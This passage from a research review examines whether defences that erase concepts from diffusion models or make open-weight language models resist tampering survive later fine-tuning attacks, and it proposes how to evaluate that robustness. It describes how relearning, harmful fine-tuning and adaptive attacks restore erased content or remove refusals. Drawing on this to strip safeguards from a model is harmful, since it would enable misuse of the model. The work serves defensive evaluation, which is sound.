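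Hardening only delayed the revival of golf balls until checkpoint 4. George and colleagues saw golf balls return at the same checkpoint in an ESD-u model with no hardening, so the delay is no larger than the difference between two laboratories' unhardened models. After ESD-x, revival stayed at checkpoint 4 for all four values of $\gamma$ and both sets of harmless concepts. Hardening also didn't help where UCE had failed to erase golf balls, and recognition reached 95% with or without it.

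Aladawi and colleagues chose the best settings after seeing the revival results. Van Gogh did not return with $\gamma=0.5$ or $0.7$ but returned at checkpoint 8 with $0.3$ and $0.9$, while golf ball erasure was most stable with $0.9$. With their recommended default of $0.7$, golf balls returned at checkpoint 3. The results also depended on the choice of harmless concepts. With $\gamma=0.9$, golf balls returned at checkpoint 2 when the harmless concepts were other sports balls and at checkpoint 4 when they were objects that look like golf balls.

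The experiments lack an important control for extra training. Hardening an ESD model trains it on the erasure loss for another 100 steps, and longer unlearning can reduce revival by itself, as it did for SalUn. Running the same 100 steps without the projection would separate the two effects. The results vary with $\gamma$, so the projection probably has some influence, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from it.

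In the same test, Meta-Unlearning, which does simulate an attack, had the opposite pattern on ESD-u. Golf balls didn't come back, but Van Gogh's style did at checkpoint 7. Aladawi and colleagues conclude that projection suits styles and simulation suits objects, but one style and one object are too few to support that rule. Projection took about six minutes, compared with two hours for Meta-Unlearning.

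### Can later fine-tuning undo the hardening?

Aladawi and colleagues' golf-ball results contradict their claim that with their method "subsequent fine-tuning cannot undo the achieved erasure". The algorithm contradicts it too, because the defender applies the gradient projection only during the 100 hardening steps and then releases ordinary weights. When someone else fine-tunes the released model, their gradients are not projected.

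The stated rationale for the method is that the harmless concepts share visual features with the erased one, so the projection blocks the updates most likely to restore it. That would make sense if the projection applied to later fine-tuning, but it limits the defender's own updates during hardening. There it has the opposite effect, because the more the subspace covers the features of an erased concept such as golf balls, the less those updates can change how the model responds to it.

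A weaker version of the claim does follow from the mathematics. For a layer that multiplies its input by $W$, the gradient is

$$G=\sum_i e_i\,r_i^{\top},$$

where $r_i$ is an input and $e_i$ is the error signal that reaches the layer's output. Each row of $G$ is a combination of the inputs. If all the inputs in a later fine-tuning run lie in the subspace, so does the gradient, and plain gradient descent can't touch the changes made during hardening, which lie outside it.

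In the example above, a hardening step of size 0.1 changes the row of weights by $(0,-0.04)$. A later picture with activation $(1,0)$ can move only the first weight. A picture with activation $(1,1)$ and an error signal of $-0.5$ raises both weights by 0.05, which more than cancels the hardening. Protection therefore depends on how closely the new pictures resemble the harmless concepts the defender chose.

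Several common choices break the condition. Adam's rescaling can move the update out of the subspace. LoRA usually initializes $A$ randomly, so its updates also point partly outside the subspace. The original ESD edit came before the projection, so fine-tuning may undo some of that edit even if it leaves the hardening intact. An evaluator could measure how much of each fine-tuning update falls outside the subspace and check whether this predicts revival.

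The same formula suggests that hardening does little to UCE and Receler models. Their extra training uses the harmless prompts themselves, whose gradients lie mostly in the subspace, so the projection removes most of each update. The changes for Receler were indeed small. UCE's larger drop on Van Gogh, from 24% to 14%, could amount to only two pictures.

Aladawi and colleagues didn't report an attack designed against their method. The obvious attack would train on data whose activations fall outside the subspace, which may include pictures of the erased concept. A single-stage run on golf-ball pictures, with and without hardening, would show how much the projection slows such an attack.

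A hosted fine-tuning service could enforce the projection because it runs the training itself. If it applied $P$ to every customer's updates, later training couldn't change how each layer responds to inputs in the subspace. This would bring the method much closer to its claim, but customers might then struggle to teach the model anything resembling the protected concepts. Aladawi and colleagues warn that a high $\gamma$ can block useful fine-tuning as well as revival, so a service would have to measure both effects.

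## What happened when language-model defences met longer and more varied attacks?

Most language-model defences lost much of their measured protection when other researchers trained for longer or changed details of the attack. A few kept some of it, usually on one model, against a mild attack, or with a loss of general ability. Several of the language-model defences have the same design as ResAlign, Meta-Unlearning or GIFT, and independent groups have tested them more thoroughly than those three diffusion-model defences.

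Some defences keep a chat model refusing harmful requests that it could still answer. Others are closer to concept erasure because they try to remove dangerous knowledge, for example about biological weapons.

### The same attack, run five times

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested two defences, RepNoise and TAR, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using models that the defences' developers had released. RepNoise pushes a model's activations on harmful questions towards random noise, much as GIFT does for unwanted concepts. TAR, a simulated-attack defence, first scrambles the model's activations for hazardous biology and then trains the model against simulated fine-tuning.

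RepNoise's original code didn't shuffle the training data, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on and ran the published attack with five random seeds. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful attack run left the model about as harmful as one with no defence. They tested TAR with four-option questions on biosecurity, on which guessing scores 25%. The original evaluation had reported that two attacks recovered no knowledge and a third brought the score to about 45%. With five seeds, the most successful run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the score before unlearning. The published figures fell within the new range, so the original experiments had probably sampled one result from a wide spread.

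Other small changes had similar effects. Attacks on both defences were more consistent when run with a standard training library than with the developers' own code. TAR's resistance to some attacks seemed to come from very large gradients in the first few steps, which made the loss jump and probably damaged the model. When Qi and colleagues chose a learning-rate schedule that avoided the jump, the attack reliably recovered the knowledge. The attack used the ordinary loss, but it was adaptive because they had first worked out how the defence worked.

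Training on unrelated data also restored much of what both models had lost. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough. For TAR, Qi and colleagues trained on the retain set, as DiMRA does with diffusion models. An early release of TAR went from a score of about 25% to over 45% without any training when they put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. A later release fixed this, but it was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

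*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, already reported that the method's resistance was uneven against LoRA-style training and some learning rates outside the range used in its training. Such exceptions are easy to miss in an average, and in the version that Qi and colleagues examined, 20 of the 28 test attacks were the same kind of fine-tuning on one dataset with different settings. Qi and colleagues would prefer claims like the ratings for safes, one of which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

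### Fifteen defences, four losses

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen language-model defences and sorted them into four templates. All four templates build on an alignment loss $L_{\text{align}}$, which rewards refusing harmful requests and answering ordinary ones well. $L_h$ is the loss on harmful answers and $L_c$ the loss on ordinary tasks.

| Template | Training loss | Examples | Nearest diffusion defence |
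|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | $\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_c(\theta)$ | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning | no close match |
| Information removal | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta)-\beta L_h(\theta)+\alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta)$ | RepNoise | GIFT |
| Look-ahead | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta')$ | TAR, Booster, CTRAP | ResAlign, IMMA, Meta-Unlearning |
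| Coupling trap | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+L_{\text{couple}}(\theta)$ | SEAM, the language-model SDD | Meta-Unlearning, in part |

In the first template, $\delta$ is a limited change to the weights or activations, and the model has to stay safe under the worst such change. $R_{\text{purge}}$ removes useful structure from activations on harmful inputs. In the third template, $\theta'$ is the result of a simulated attack, and $R$ penalises any property of $\theta'$ that the defender doesn't want. $L_{\text{couple}}$ ties progress on harmful data to damage elsewhere. The last column is an inference, since the survey covers only language models.

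The templates overlap. The defence AntiDote, for example, appears under the first template in the survey's table and under the third in its text. Every template prepares the model for only a limited version of the attacker, and nothing enforces the protection after release. Zloczower and colleagues therefore predicted that enough further training would move the weights out of the protected region.

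### Three passes over the data

To test this, they applied six of the defences to four chat models with seven or eight billion weights. They attacked every defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run used the ordinary loss and went through 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs three times. A judge called StrongREJECT scored the models' answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the harmful request.

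In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, with rises from 0.022 to 0.520 and a mean of 0.372. Because that count includes any rise, however small, a comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference by then.

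Zloczower and colleagues conclude that the defences mostly delay an attack, but the delay was often short. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass, over the same part of training as in the undefended model.

Some runs went differently. All four below used the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability, release → end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
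| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | peak 0.363, end 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

VAA was the clearest exception, keeping harmfulness low on Zephyr at all three learning rates. This came with a large loss of general ability, which was 0.664 in the undefended Zephyr. On Qwen3, the attack reduced a VAA model to roughly the score expected from guessing among four options. Self-destruction defences such as CTRAP aim for this result, although VAA isn't one of them. On Zephyr, however, the CTRAP model became harmful while losing only 0.073 in general ability.

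Zloczower and colleagues used a single seed for each run, which is a weakness given what Qi and colleagues found. Zloczower and colleagues also tested only one dataset and no defence from the information-removal template. Their curves show harmfulness and ability but not how far the weights moved. The erosion is therefore consistent with their prediction, but the results don't establish that leaving a protected region caused it.

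### Searching for the worst case

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) varied the attack itself, not only its length. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight language models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other groups had hardened. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful one that left the model with at least 90% of its original score on a general test. Without this limit, the most harmful configuration of one attack on Qwen3-8B lowered the model's score on that test from 59% to 18%.

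Every model reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Attacks that trained the weights on harmful data differed little from one another, and all averaged at least 0.76. The strongest form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful training data with jailbreak-style prompts, averaged 0.84. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data, with well-chosen settings, came close, averaging 0.82 for full fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA. Fine-tuning on harmless data did much less damage, averaging 0.35 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 0.85 for malicious attacks. An attack on internal representations, which leaves the weights unchanged, was also fairly mild on models with seven or eight billion weights.

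The released TAR model lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but its general score was about 0.18 even before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves. On both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the seven had average scores under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's.

Some defences did better against a weaker attack that used 2% harmful data and at most 64 steps. With tuned settings, Booster lowered the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against the full LoRA attack, every version tested scored at least 0.82. Such a defence could help a user whose data contains a few bad examples, even if it does little to stop a determined attacker.

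### Practising against longer attacks

If short practice runs are the problem, a defender can try longer ones. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, which simulates 300 steps of harmful fine-tuning and records the total change in the weights, $\delta$. It then trains the model for 1,000 steps on

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta),$$

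where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on safe answers, and repeats the cycle 15 times. ResAlign also averages over the weights before and after simulated fine-tuning. By reusing each $\delta$ for many steps, PATCHER keeps the cost down to 2.25 hours, compared with one hour for ordinary safety training.

In the main test, the attack fine-tuned a small model of 1.5 billion weights for 2,000 steps on a mixture that was one-fifth harmful. The table gives the percentage of prompts from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, that then received a fully harmful answer. PATCHER had been trained on other examples from BeaverTails.

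| Training before release | Attack data from BeaverTails | From PKU-SafeRLHF | From Toxic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 68.2 | 77.7 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 92.1 | 97.0 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 37.1 | 71.4 |

PATCHER still protected against attacks much longer than its 300 practice steps, but it lost most of its protection when the attack data came from Toxic-DPO. Its protection also weakened as the attacker used more examples. Lengthening the practice runs from 50 to 300 steps helped a lot, and lengthening them further helped less.

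The paper's theory supports longer practice but also implies a limit. For a small learning rate $h$, the relative error in the gradient that the defender follows is at most about

$$h\,M_-N_{\text{real}}+h\,M_+G\,(N_{\text{real}}-N_{\text{sim}}).$$

$N_{\text{sim}}$ and $N_{\text{real}}$ are the numbers of steps in the simulated and real attacks. $M_-$ and $M_+$ are upper limits on the curvature of the harmful and safe losses, and $G$ is an upper limit on the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. Lengthening the simulated attack shrinks only the second term of the bound. The first term grows with the length of the real attack, even if the simulated attack is just as long. Under the exact form of the bound, if $hM_-$ is 0.001, the permitted error passes 100% after 693 steps, even if the simulated attack matches the real one perfectly. The defence may still work beyond that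 point, but the bound no longer guarantees that the defender's steps help. The derivation also assumes that the defender simulates the attack on the attacker's own data.

### Leaving later training with nothing to gain

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, avoid simulated attacks. Their method, ILU, adds a penalty to an existing unlearning loss:

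$$L_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}L_{\text{ft}}(w\circ\theta)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2.$$

The number $w$ scales the model's output, and $L_{\text{ft}}$ is the loss on an unrelated dataset, here school maths problems. The penalty is zero when scaling the output slightly up or down wouldn't reduce that loss. Like DiMUM, ILU aims to leave later training with little to correct. But the penalty measures only the effect of scaling the output, so the gradient for the individual weights could still be large.

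ILU worked well against harmless fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues measured forget quality, the share of questions on hazardous biology that the model gets wrong. The original model scored 0.36. RMU, an unlearning method that steers activations towards random vectors, raised this to 0.68, but the score averaged only 0.42 during fine-tuning on six harmless tasks. Adding ILU raised that average to 0.65. On a Llama model, ILU matched TAR's average and took 118 minutes to train, compared with 7,442 for TAR.

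ILU did less well in a small relearning attack with 60 examples of the unlearned material. Forget quality fell to 0.36 with RMU alone and to 0.54 with ILU, so ILU lost 44% of its lead over the original model. RMU with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a robust-basin method, fell only from 0.66 to 0.60. A related SAM defence was among the six that eroded in the test by Zloczower and colleagues, which trained the model on 27,000 examples, counting repeats. That test measured refusals instead of knowledge, so the comparison is rough, but the much larger attack probably explains part of the difference.

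### What carries over to diffusion models?

The order of moves is the same for diffusion models, and their simulated-attack defences also train against short runs. The limited evidence from diffusion models agrees with the language-model results. Meta-Unlearning's protection faded as the attack continued, and ResAlign, like ILU, held up much better against fine-tuning on harmless data than on data showing the unlearned content. Defences in both fields were also weak against fine-tuning methods they had not trained against. TAR was weak against LoRA, as was a ResAlign model trained only against full fine-tuning.

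Advice on how to build a defence may transfer less well between language models and diffusion models. Varied practice data accounted for most of the improvement in ResAlign, a diffusion-model defence, but ILU, a language-model defence, did no better with three datasets than with one.

The effect sizes don't transfer to diffusion models. StrongREJECT grades how useful a text is, while IP counts flagged images, so a rise of 0.372 in one has no equivalent in the other. The training losses also differ. A chat model that refuses usually still contains the information needed to answer, and training on harmful answers directly teaches it to comply. An erased diffusion model has to relearn how to denoise the concept at many noise levels, and its loss can fall before a recognisable golf ball appears. The tests by Zloczower and colleagues and by Hossain and colleagues mostly concern refusal, so the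 results for TAR and ILU on hazardous knowledge are a closer guide to erasure, although the loss in those attacks also differs from the diffusion loss.

Diffusion models also learn new visual concepts from a few pictures, whereas a language model wouldn't learn biosecurity from a few pages of text. If somebody repeated the 72-run experiment on diffusion models with pictures of golf balls, and the concept revived in every run, we could learn little about the defences without a control model that had never known the concept. Liu and Zhang's DreamBooth test lacked this control. Long runs on harmless images avoid the problem, because a model can't learn what a golf ball looks like from pictures of parachutes. The longest such run that Li and colleagues report for ResAlign is 500 steps.

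## How should a robustness evaluation include adaptive attacks?

A robustness evaluation should report the greatest revival of the erased concept that any tested attack achieves within a stated budget, counting only attacked models that still generate other images well. Some attacks should target the particular defence. As a control, the evaluation should apply the same fine-tuning to a model that never learned the concept. No published evaluation of an erased diffusion model seems to do all of this.

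Existing benchmarks mostly test attacks that use prompts. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve unlearning techniques on nine metrics. All three of its adversarial tests search for prompts, and all but one of the techniques run on Stable Diffusion v1.4. *UnlearnCanvas* (2024) covers painting styles and objects, and tests adversarial prompts and a series of unlearning requests. The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) covers 33 concepts, such as celebrities and cartoon characters, and includes prompts in languages other than English. None of the three seems to train a model further to restore what it has unlearned. The SPQR benchmark does train models further, but on harmless data.

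### Who is attacking, and with what?

Before running any attack, the evaluator should fix the threat model by specifying what the attacker can change, what they know about the defence and the erased concept, and which images they have. Hossain and colleagues treat accidental and malicious changes to a language model as separate threats, and evaluations of erased diffusion models should likewise report results for the two separately.

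Evaluators should also state in the threat model whether the attacker has the original model. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* tested relearning by training the erased model to match the noise predictions of the original Stable Diffusion v1.4. An attacker without the original couldn't do this.

An evaluation should run attacks for many more iterations than the defence's developer tested. Zloczower and colleagues cite advice from Carlini and colleagues to plot an attack's success against its length and check that doubling the length doesn't increase success. Almost all attackers who can run 100 iterations can also run 1,000, so an evaluator could make each tested length ten times the previous one.

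### Was the concept gone to begin with?

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) run three checks on each combination of prompt and random seed before testing a concept. The original model must draw the concept, the original model must not draw it when the prompt names something else ("dog" instead of "cat"), and the erased model must not draw it. If only the last check fails, they record an erasure failure. UCE would have failed that check for golf balls, which a classifier still recognised in most images after the edit.

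The original model's score is also the baseline for measuring how much of a concept an attack has revived. Shi and colleagues' classifier recognised Monet's style in only 47% of the original model's pictures, so a score of 47% after an attack would be a full recovery.

Defences often start from different levels of erasure, which makes the rise in revival hard to compare. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) deals with this by saving a copy of a language model after every pass of unlearning and attacking each copy. It then compares methods using copies that had forgotten equally well, with held-out questions to measure what the attack recovered. The same approach could show how much of ResAlign's lead over RECE comes from its lower starting point.

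### From harmless training to designed attacks

The attacks should run from mild to strong, with a comparison at each stage.

| Stage | Training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Benign fine-tuning | varied harmless pictures, screened for the concept and unlike the defender's retain set | the unedited model after the same training |
| Standard relearning | pictures of the concept, plain loss, default settings | a plainly erased model and one that never learned the concept |
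| Swept settings | the same pictures, with different learning rates, optimisers, lengths and choices of weights | an equally large sweep on every other defence |
| Modified loss | the same pictures, with a loss aimed at the defence | plain loss with the same number of trials |
| Staged run | the same pictures, in an order aimed at the defence | the same pictures, shuffled into one stage |
| Unseen attacks | whatever an outside tester chooses once the defence is final | the strongest result from the earlier stages |

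The benign stage should include subjects close to and far from the erased concept, because the distance may matter. Suriyakumar and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned on other fictional characters, such as Luigi and Gandalf, in their Iron Man test.

Each attack also has to work on a model with no special defence, or its failure on a defended one is little evidence that the defence works. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) tried five optimiser settings for relearning in language models and concluded that three of them were not really attacks. With SGD, no model recovered anything, including a control that had never seen the forgotten data. With Adafactor, every model lost its general ability. Li and colleagues also reported low revival with SGD in their sweep on ResAlign. Running the same setting on a model erased without a special defence would show whether ResAlign was responsible for the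 low revival.

To design an attack, the evaluator lists what the defence assumes about later training and breaks one assumption at a time. ResAlign's own adaptive test did this in part, by using a training objective that favoured moving the weights away from the released model. If an attack fails, the evaluator should check whether it broke the assumption, for instance by measuring how far the weights moved.

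An outside tester should choose some of the attacks after the defence is final. Hossain and colleagues cite a review of language model research by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. Testing by other researchers found that the best defences resisted several hundred. If developers use the outside tester's results to adjust the defence, they shouldn't then report the same attacks as unseen.

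### Crediting the loss or the stages

A modified loss and a staged schedule may work only in combination, so the evaluator needs four runs: neither change, each change alone, and both together. If $r_0$, $r_L$, $r_S$ and $r_{LS}$ are the revival rates in that order, with $L$ for the loss and $S$ for the stages, then

$$r_{LS}-r_L-r_S+r_0$$

is the part of the gain that appears only when the two changes act together.

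All four need the same images, trained weights, number of steps and amount of tuning. Equal steps don't always mean equal compute, because a loss based on matching a second model's predictions requires running that model at every step. The evaluator should therefore report both steps and computing time.

### The worst case at each budget

The headline measure is a curve. Let $\mathcal{A}(B)$ be all the attacked models that an attacker could produce for a total cost of $B$, in an order fixed in advance and with failed runs included. Checkpoints saved during a run count too, because the attacker can stop at any of them. The evaluator picks the strongest attack on one set of prompts and measures it on another:

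$$a^*(B)=\arg\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}(B),\;Q(\theta_a)\ge q_{\min}}\text{Rev}_{\text{select}}(\theta_a),\qquad W(B)=\text{Rev}_{\text{report}}\big(\theta_{a^*(B)}\big).$$

Revival $\text{Rev}$, quality $Q$ and the floor $q_{\min}$ are those of the attacker's problem. Plotting $W$ against $B$ gives the worst-case curve.

Separate prompts are necessary for choosing an attack configuration and measuring its success, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Suppose 40 configurations each bring golf balls back in 20% of images on average, and the evaluator generates 100 images for each. The highest of the 40 scores will be about 29% on average. Retesting the chosen configuration with new prompts and seeds would average 20%.

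Shi and colleagues split their prompts by scene family, so the test prompts aren't near copies of the ones used for tuning. Their main table is still somewhat biased because, for each concept and erasure method, it reports the better test result from two ways of choosing layers.

The curve includes the compute used to find an attack, but repeating a published attack takes much less because it requires only the final run. The evaluator should also report the compute for that run.

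The quality floor also affects the result. When Hossain and colleagues allowed language models to lose 20% of their general score instead of 10%, the most harmful attack became stronger, especially on two small models. An evaluator can show this effect by plotting the curve for two or three floors. If FID sets the floor, every measurement should use the same number of images. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) measured an FID of about 12 for a diffusion transformer whose developers had reported about 2.3. They attribute the difference to their smaller sample.

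An evaluation should also check image quality before the attack. Mandal and Gottwald unlearned the handwritten digit 1 by raising the model's loss on it. The digit disappeared, but FID rose from 20.7 to 612, so the other digits had become unrecognisable too. The same model showed no recovery in a relearning test. Without a minimum quality requirement, the evaluation would rank this broken model as the most robust.

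Further training can also repair general damage from unlearning, and this repair then looks like relearning. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a relearning attack on one badly damaged language model raised its score on the unlearned material by 17 percentage points, but its general score rose from 26% to 55%, so the attack had mostly repaired the model. Something similar can happen with image models. *BEND* (2026) unlearns memorised pictures from Stable Diffusion and tests relearning by training on related images, scoring models after 25, 50 and 100 steps with three seeds. This training raised the image quality of a method it was compared with, and after 25 steps the two methods scored alike on both quality and copying. Evaluators should therefore plot quality alongside revival of the unlearned content at every checkpoint.

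### Recovery or learning anew?

A model that never learned the concept is the control that studies most often leave out. It is used to distinguish whether an attack recovers old knowledge or teaches the concept from scratch.

Fine-tuning can teach a model an artist's style very effectively, even if the model has seen almost no art. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, trained a text-to-image model almost entirely on photographs and then gave it a LoRA adapter for each of 17 artists, using 9 to 50 paintings per artist. When people compared the adapted model's pictures with those that Stable Diffusion v1.4 made from the artist's name alone, they preferred the adapted model's style 76% of the time. The adapters worked about as well on this model as on v1.4, which had seen a great deal of art. So if an erased model can produce Van Gogh's style again after training on his paintings,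 that is weak evidence that it had kept any knowledge of the style.

A useful comparison counts the steps to a fixed level of revival $r$:

$$S(r)=\frac{n_{\text{new}}(r)}{n_{\text{def}}(r)}.$$

Here $n_{\text{new}}$ is the number of training steps needed by the model that never learned the concept, and $n_{\text{def}}$ is the number needed by the defended model. If these are 400 and 100, $S$ is 4, and the attacker needs three-quarters fewer steps with the defended model. A value near 1 means that the defended model takes about as many steps to relearn the concept as the other model takes to learn it. Both models need the same training images, the same loss and the same set of weights updated, but each needs a separate search for good training settings.

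Mandal and Gottwald use this control, though on variational autoencoders, a simpler kind of image generator. They retrained a model from scratch without the unwanted class, then trained it and the unlearned models for 50 steps on 20 pictures of that class. Their measure is

$$\frac{|p_{50}-p_0|}{|p^{\text{new}}_{50}-p^{\text{new}}_0|},$$

where $p_t$ is the share of generated images that show the class after $t$ steps. For handwritten digits, the unlearned models scored between 0 and 0.32, so they learned the digit more slowly than the control did. For faces labelled male, four methods scored between 1.33 and 1.53, which suggests that some of the old knowledge remained.

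Each of these scores comes from one run and 128 images, so only the contrast between the datasets is reliable. Because the formula uses absolute values, a model that produced fewer of the unwanted images after the attack would still get a positive score. A score below 1 may mean either that the defence resists learning the class or that it has damaged the model's ability to learn in general.

Mandal and Gottwald did not run this test for their diffusion transformer because training another one from scratch would cost too much. *Distance Is Not Enough* uses the same kind of control for language models. No study of concept erasure in a text-to-image diffusion model seems to have used it.

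The main obstacle is the compute needed for training. Ren and colleagues' model took 11,432 GPU-hours, about 8% of the figure they give for v1.4, and could serve as a rough control for painters' styles. But its text encoder and training data differ from v1.4's, and about 0.7% of the training images the team inspected still contained artwork.

A design that needs less compute would start with an invented object. The evaluator keeps one copy of the base model unchanged, teaches the object to another copy, erases it with the defence under test, and runs the same relearning attack on both. The unchanged copy is a true control because it never learned the object. An object learned in a short fine-tuning run may be easier to remove than one learned in the original training, so this test complements attacks on familiar concepts. Running the erasure on a copy that was never taught the object would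 also show whether the defence makes a model harder to teach in general.

### When the detector is wrong

Revival is only as reliable as the detector that measures it. If the true share of images with the concept is $p$, the detector flags a share

$$f=s\,p+e\,(1-p),$$

where $s$ is the proportion of real cases it catches and $e$ is its rate of false alarms. Suppose $p$ is 40% and $e$ is 2%. A detector that catches 90% of cases flags 37% of the images. If the pictures are so distorted that it catches only half, it flags 21%, and the defence looks nearly twice as good. ResAlign's default version draws mosaics and streaks for unsafe prompts, so this isn't a remote possibility.

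Correcting for the error requires estimating $s$ and $e$ on the attacked model's own images, since a detector's accuracy on ordinary photographs may not carry over. For each defence, people should label a random sample of flagged and unflagged images as showing the concept, usable but without the concept, or unusable. Without the third label, a model that produces only noise would get a perfect safety score.

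Detectors also produce false positives. Shi and colleagues found that their detector counted some images as recovered although they contained only textures or parts of the concept, so they separately judged whether each image also matched the scene in the prompt.

### Seeds, and zero images out of 100

Randomness in the erasure, the attack and the starting noise of each image affects the results. Tests of RepNoise and TAR with five seeds showed how much the attack's seed can matter for language models. For diffusion models, the starting noise affects results even before any attack.

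*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that had produced no forbidden content with the benchmark's fixed seed. Changing only the starting noise made the content appear in up to 55% of images, depending on the erasure method. Giving more weight during erasure to starting noise that still produces the concept cut this rate by 67% on average across four methods. With one fixed seed per prompt, an evaluator could mistake the effect of different starting noise for revival caused by fine-tuning, so evaluators need to test both the released and the attacked model with many seeds per prompt.

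Even a clean result leaves room for failures. Suppose an evaluator generates 100 independent images and finds no unsafe ones. The largest true rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{100}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 0.03.$$

The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate of unsafe images is below about 3%. At that rate, 10,000 images would include about 300 unsafe ones. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the evaluator would need 2,995 images with no failures. If the detector catches only 80% of unsafe images and gives no false alarms, the 3% limit rises to 3.7%.

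The calculation assumes that the images are independent, but images from the same prompt often aren't. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* scored nudity on 1,000 images from only ten prompts. In the extreme case where all images from a prompt get the same score, 1,000 safe images would provide no more information than ten, and the limit would be 26%. Adding prompts usually provides more information than adding images per prompt.

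### Probes that leave the weights alone

Some tests look for traces of an erased concept without fine-tuning. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, applied several such tests to ten objects and three art styles erased from v1.4. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the concept.

| Method | Plain prompt | Learned embedding | Optimised prompt | Completion | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
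|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

In the completion probe, the original model runs the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model runs the rest. The noise probe adds extra noise after each step so that the image can depart from its usual path. In the version published at NeurIPS 2025, Lu and colleagues added a probe that uses a classifier to steer generation towards the erased concept.

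The ranking of methods depends on the probe. RECE resists optimised prompts nearly as well as gradient ascent does, but it does far worse against a learned embedding. STEREO, which searches for adversarial prompts during erasure, does best against optimised prompts and added noise, but the concept returns in a fifth of its completed pictures. The two most resistant methods also did the most damage to other concepts, as the last column shows (higher is better).

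These probes need their own controls. In the completion probe, the original model has already drawn part of the concept. The noise probe tries seven noise strengths and keeps the image that best matches the concept. If UCE has a 4.4% chance of drawing the concept in any one image, the best of seven ordinary images could show it up to 27% of the time, so this selection could explain UCE's whole score of 21.9%. It can't explain ESD-u's score, because seven tries with a 1% chance each would produce the concept only about 7% of the time.

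Lu and colleagues also masked part of a picture and had the model fill it in. They gave the classifier the whole picture, including the unmasked part, and it recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of images for every erased model, so the score barely distinguishes the methods.

Shi and colleagues tested the model's internal activations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations into separate features. They looked for features that respond to a concept less strongly after erasure than in the original model, then added the original response back into the erased model while it generated new scenes. For cats erased with UCE, this produced cats in 76% of images, while an equally strong change to random features produced none. Bicycles erased with SDErasure returned in 81% of images, but random features also brought them back in 44%, so the test needs this random-feature control.

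Most art styles and copyrighted characters responded only weakly. The added signal comes from the original model, so a positive result means the erased model can still use such a signal, though it may not be able to produce one itself.

Probes can't replace fine-tuning attacks. UCE did badly on most of Lu and colleagues' probes, yet the celebrities it erased did not reappear after fine-tuning. ESD-x did worse than ESD-u on every probe in the table, but when Aladawi and colleagues fine-tuned both, golf balls reappeared later with ESD-x. Evaluators could run the probes before and after each attack to check whether the scores predict the return of erased concepts, but should keep those scores out of the worst-case curve for fine-tuning.

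### Stand-in concepts and newer models

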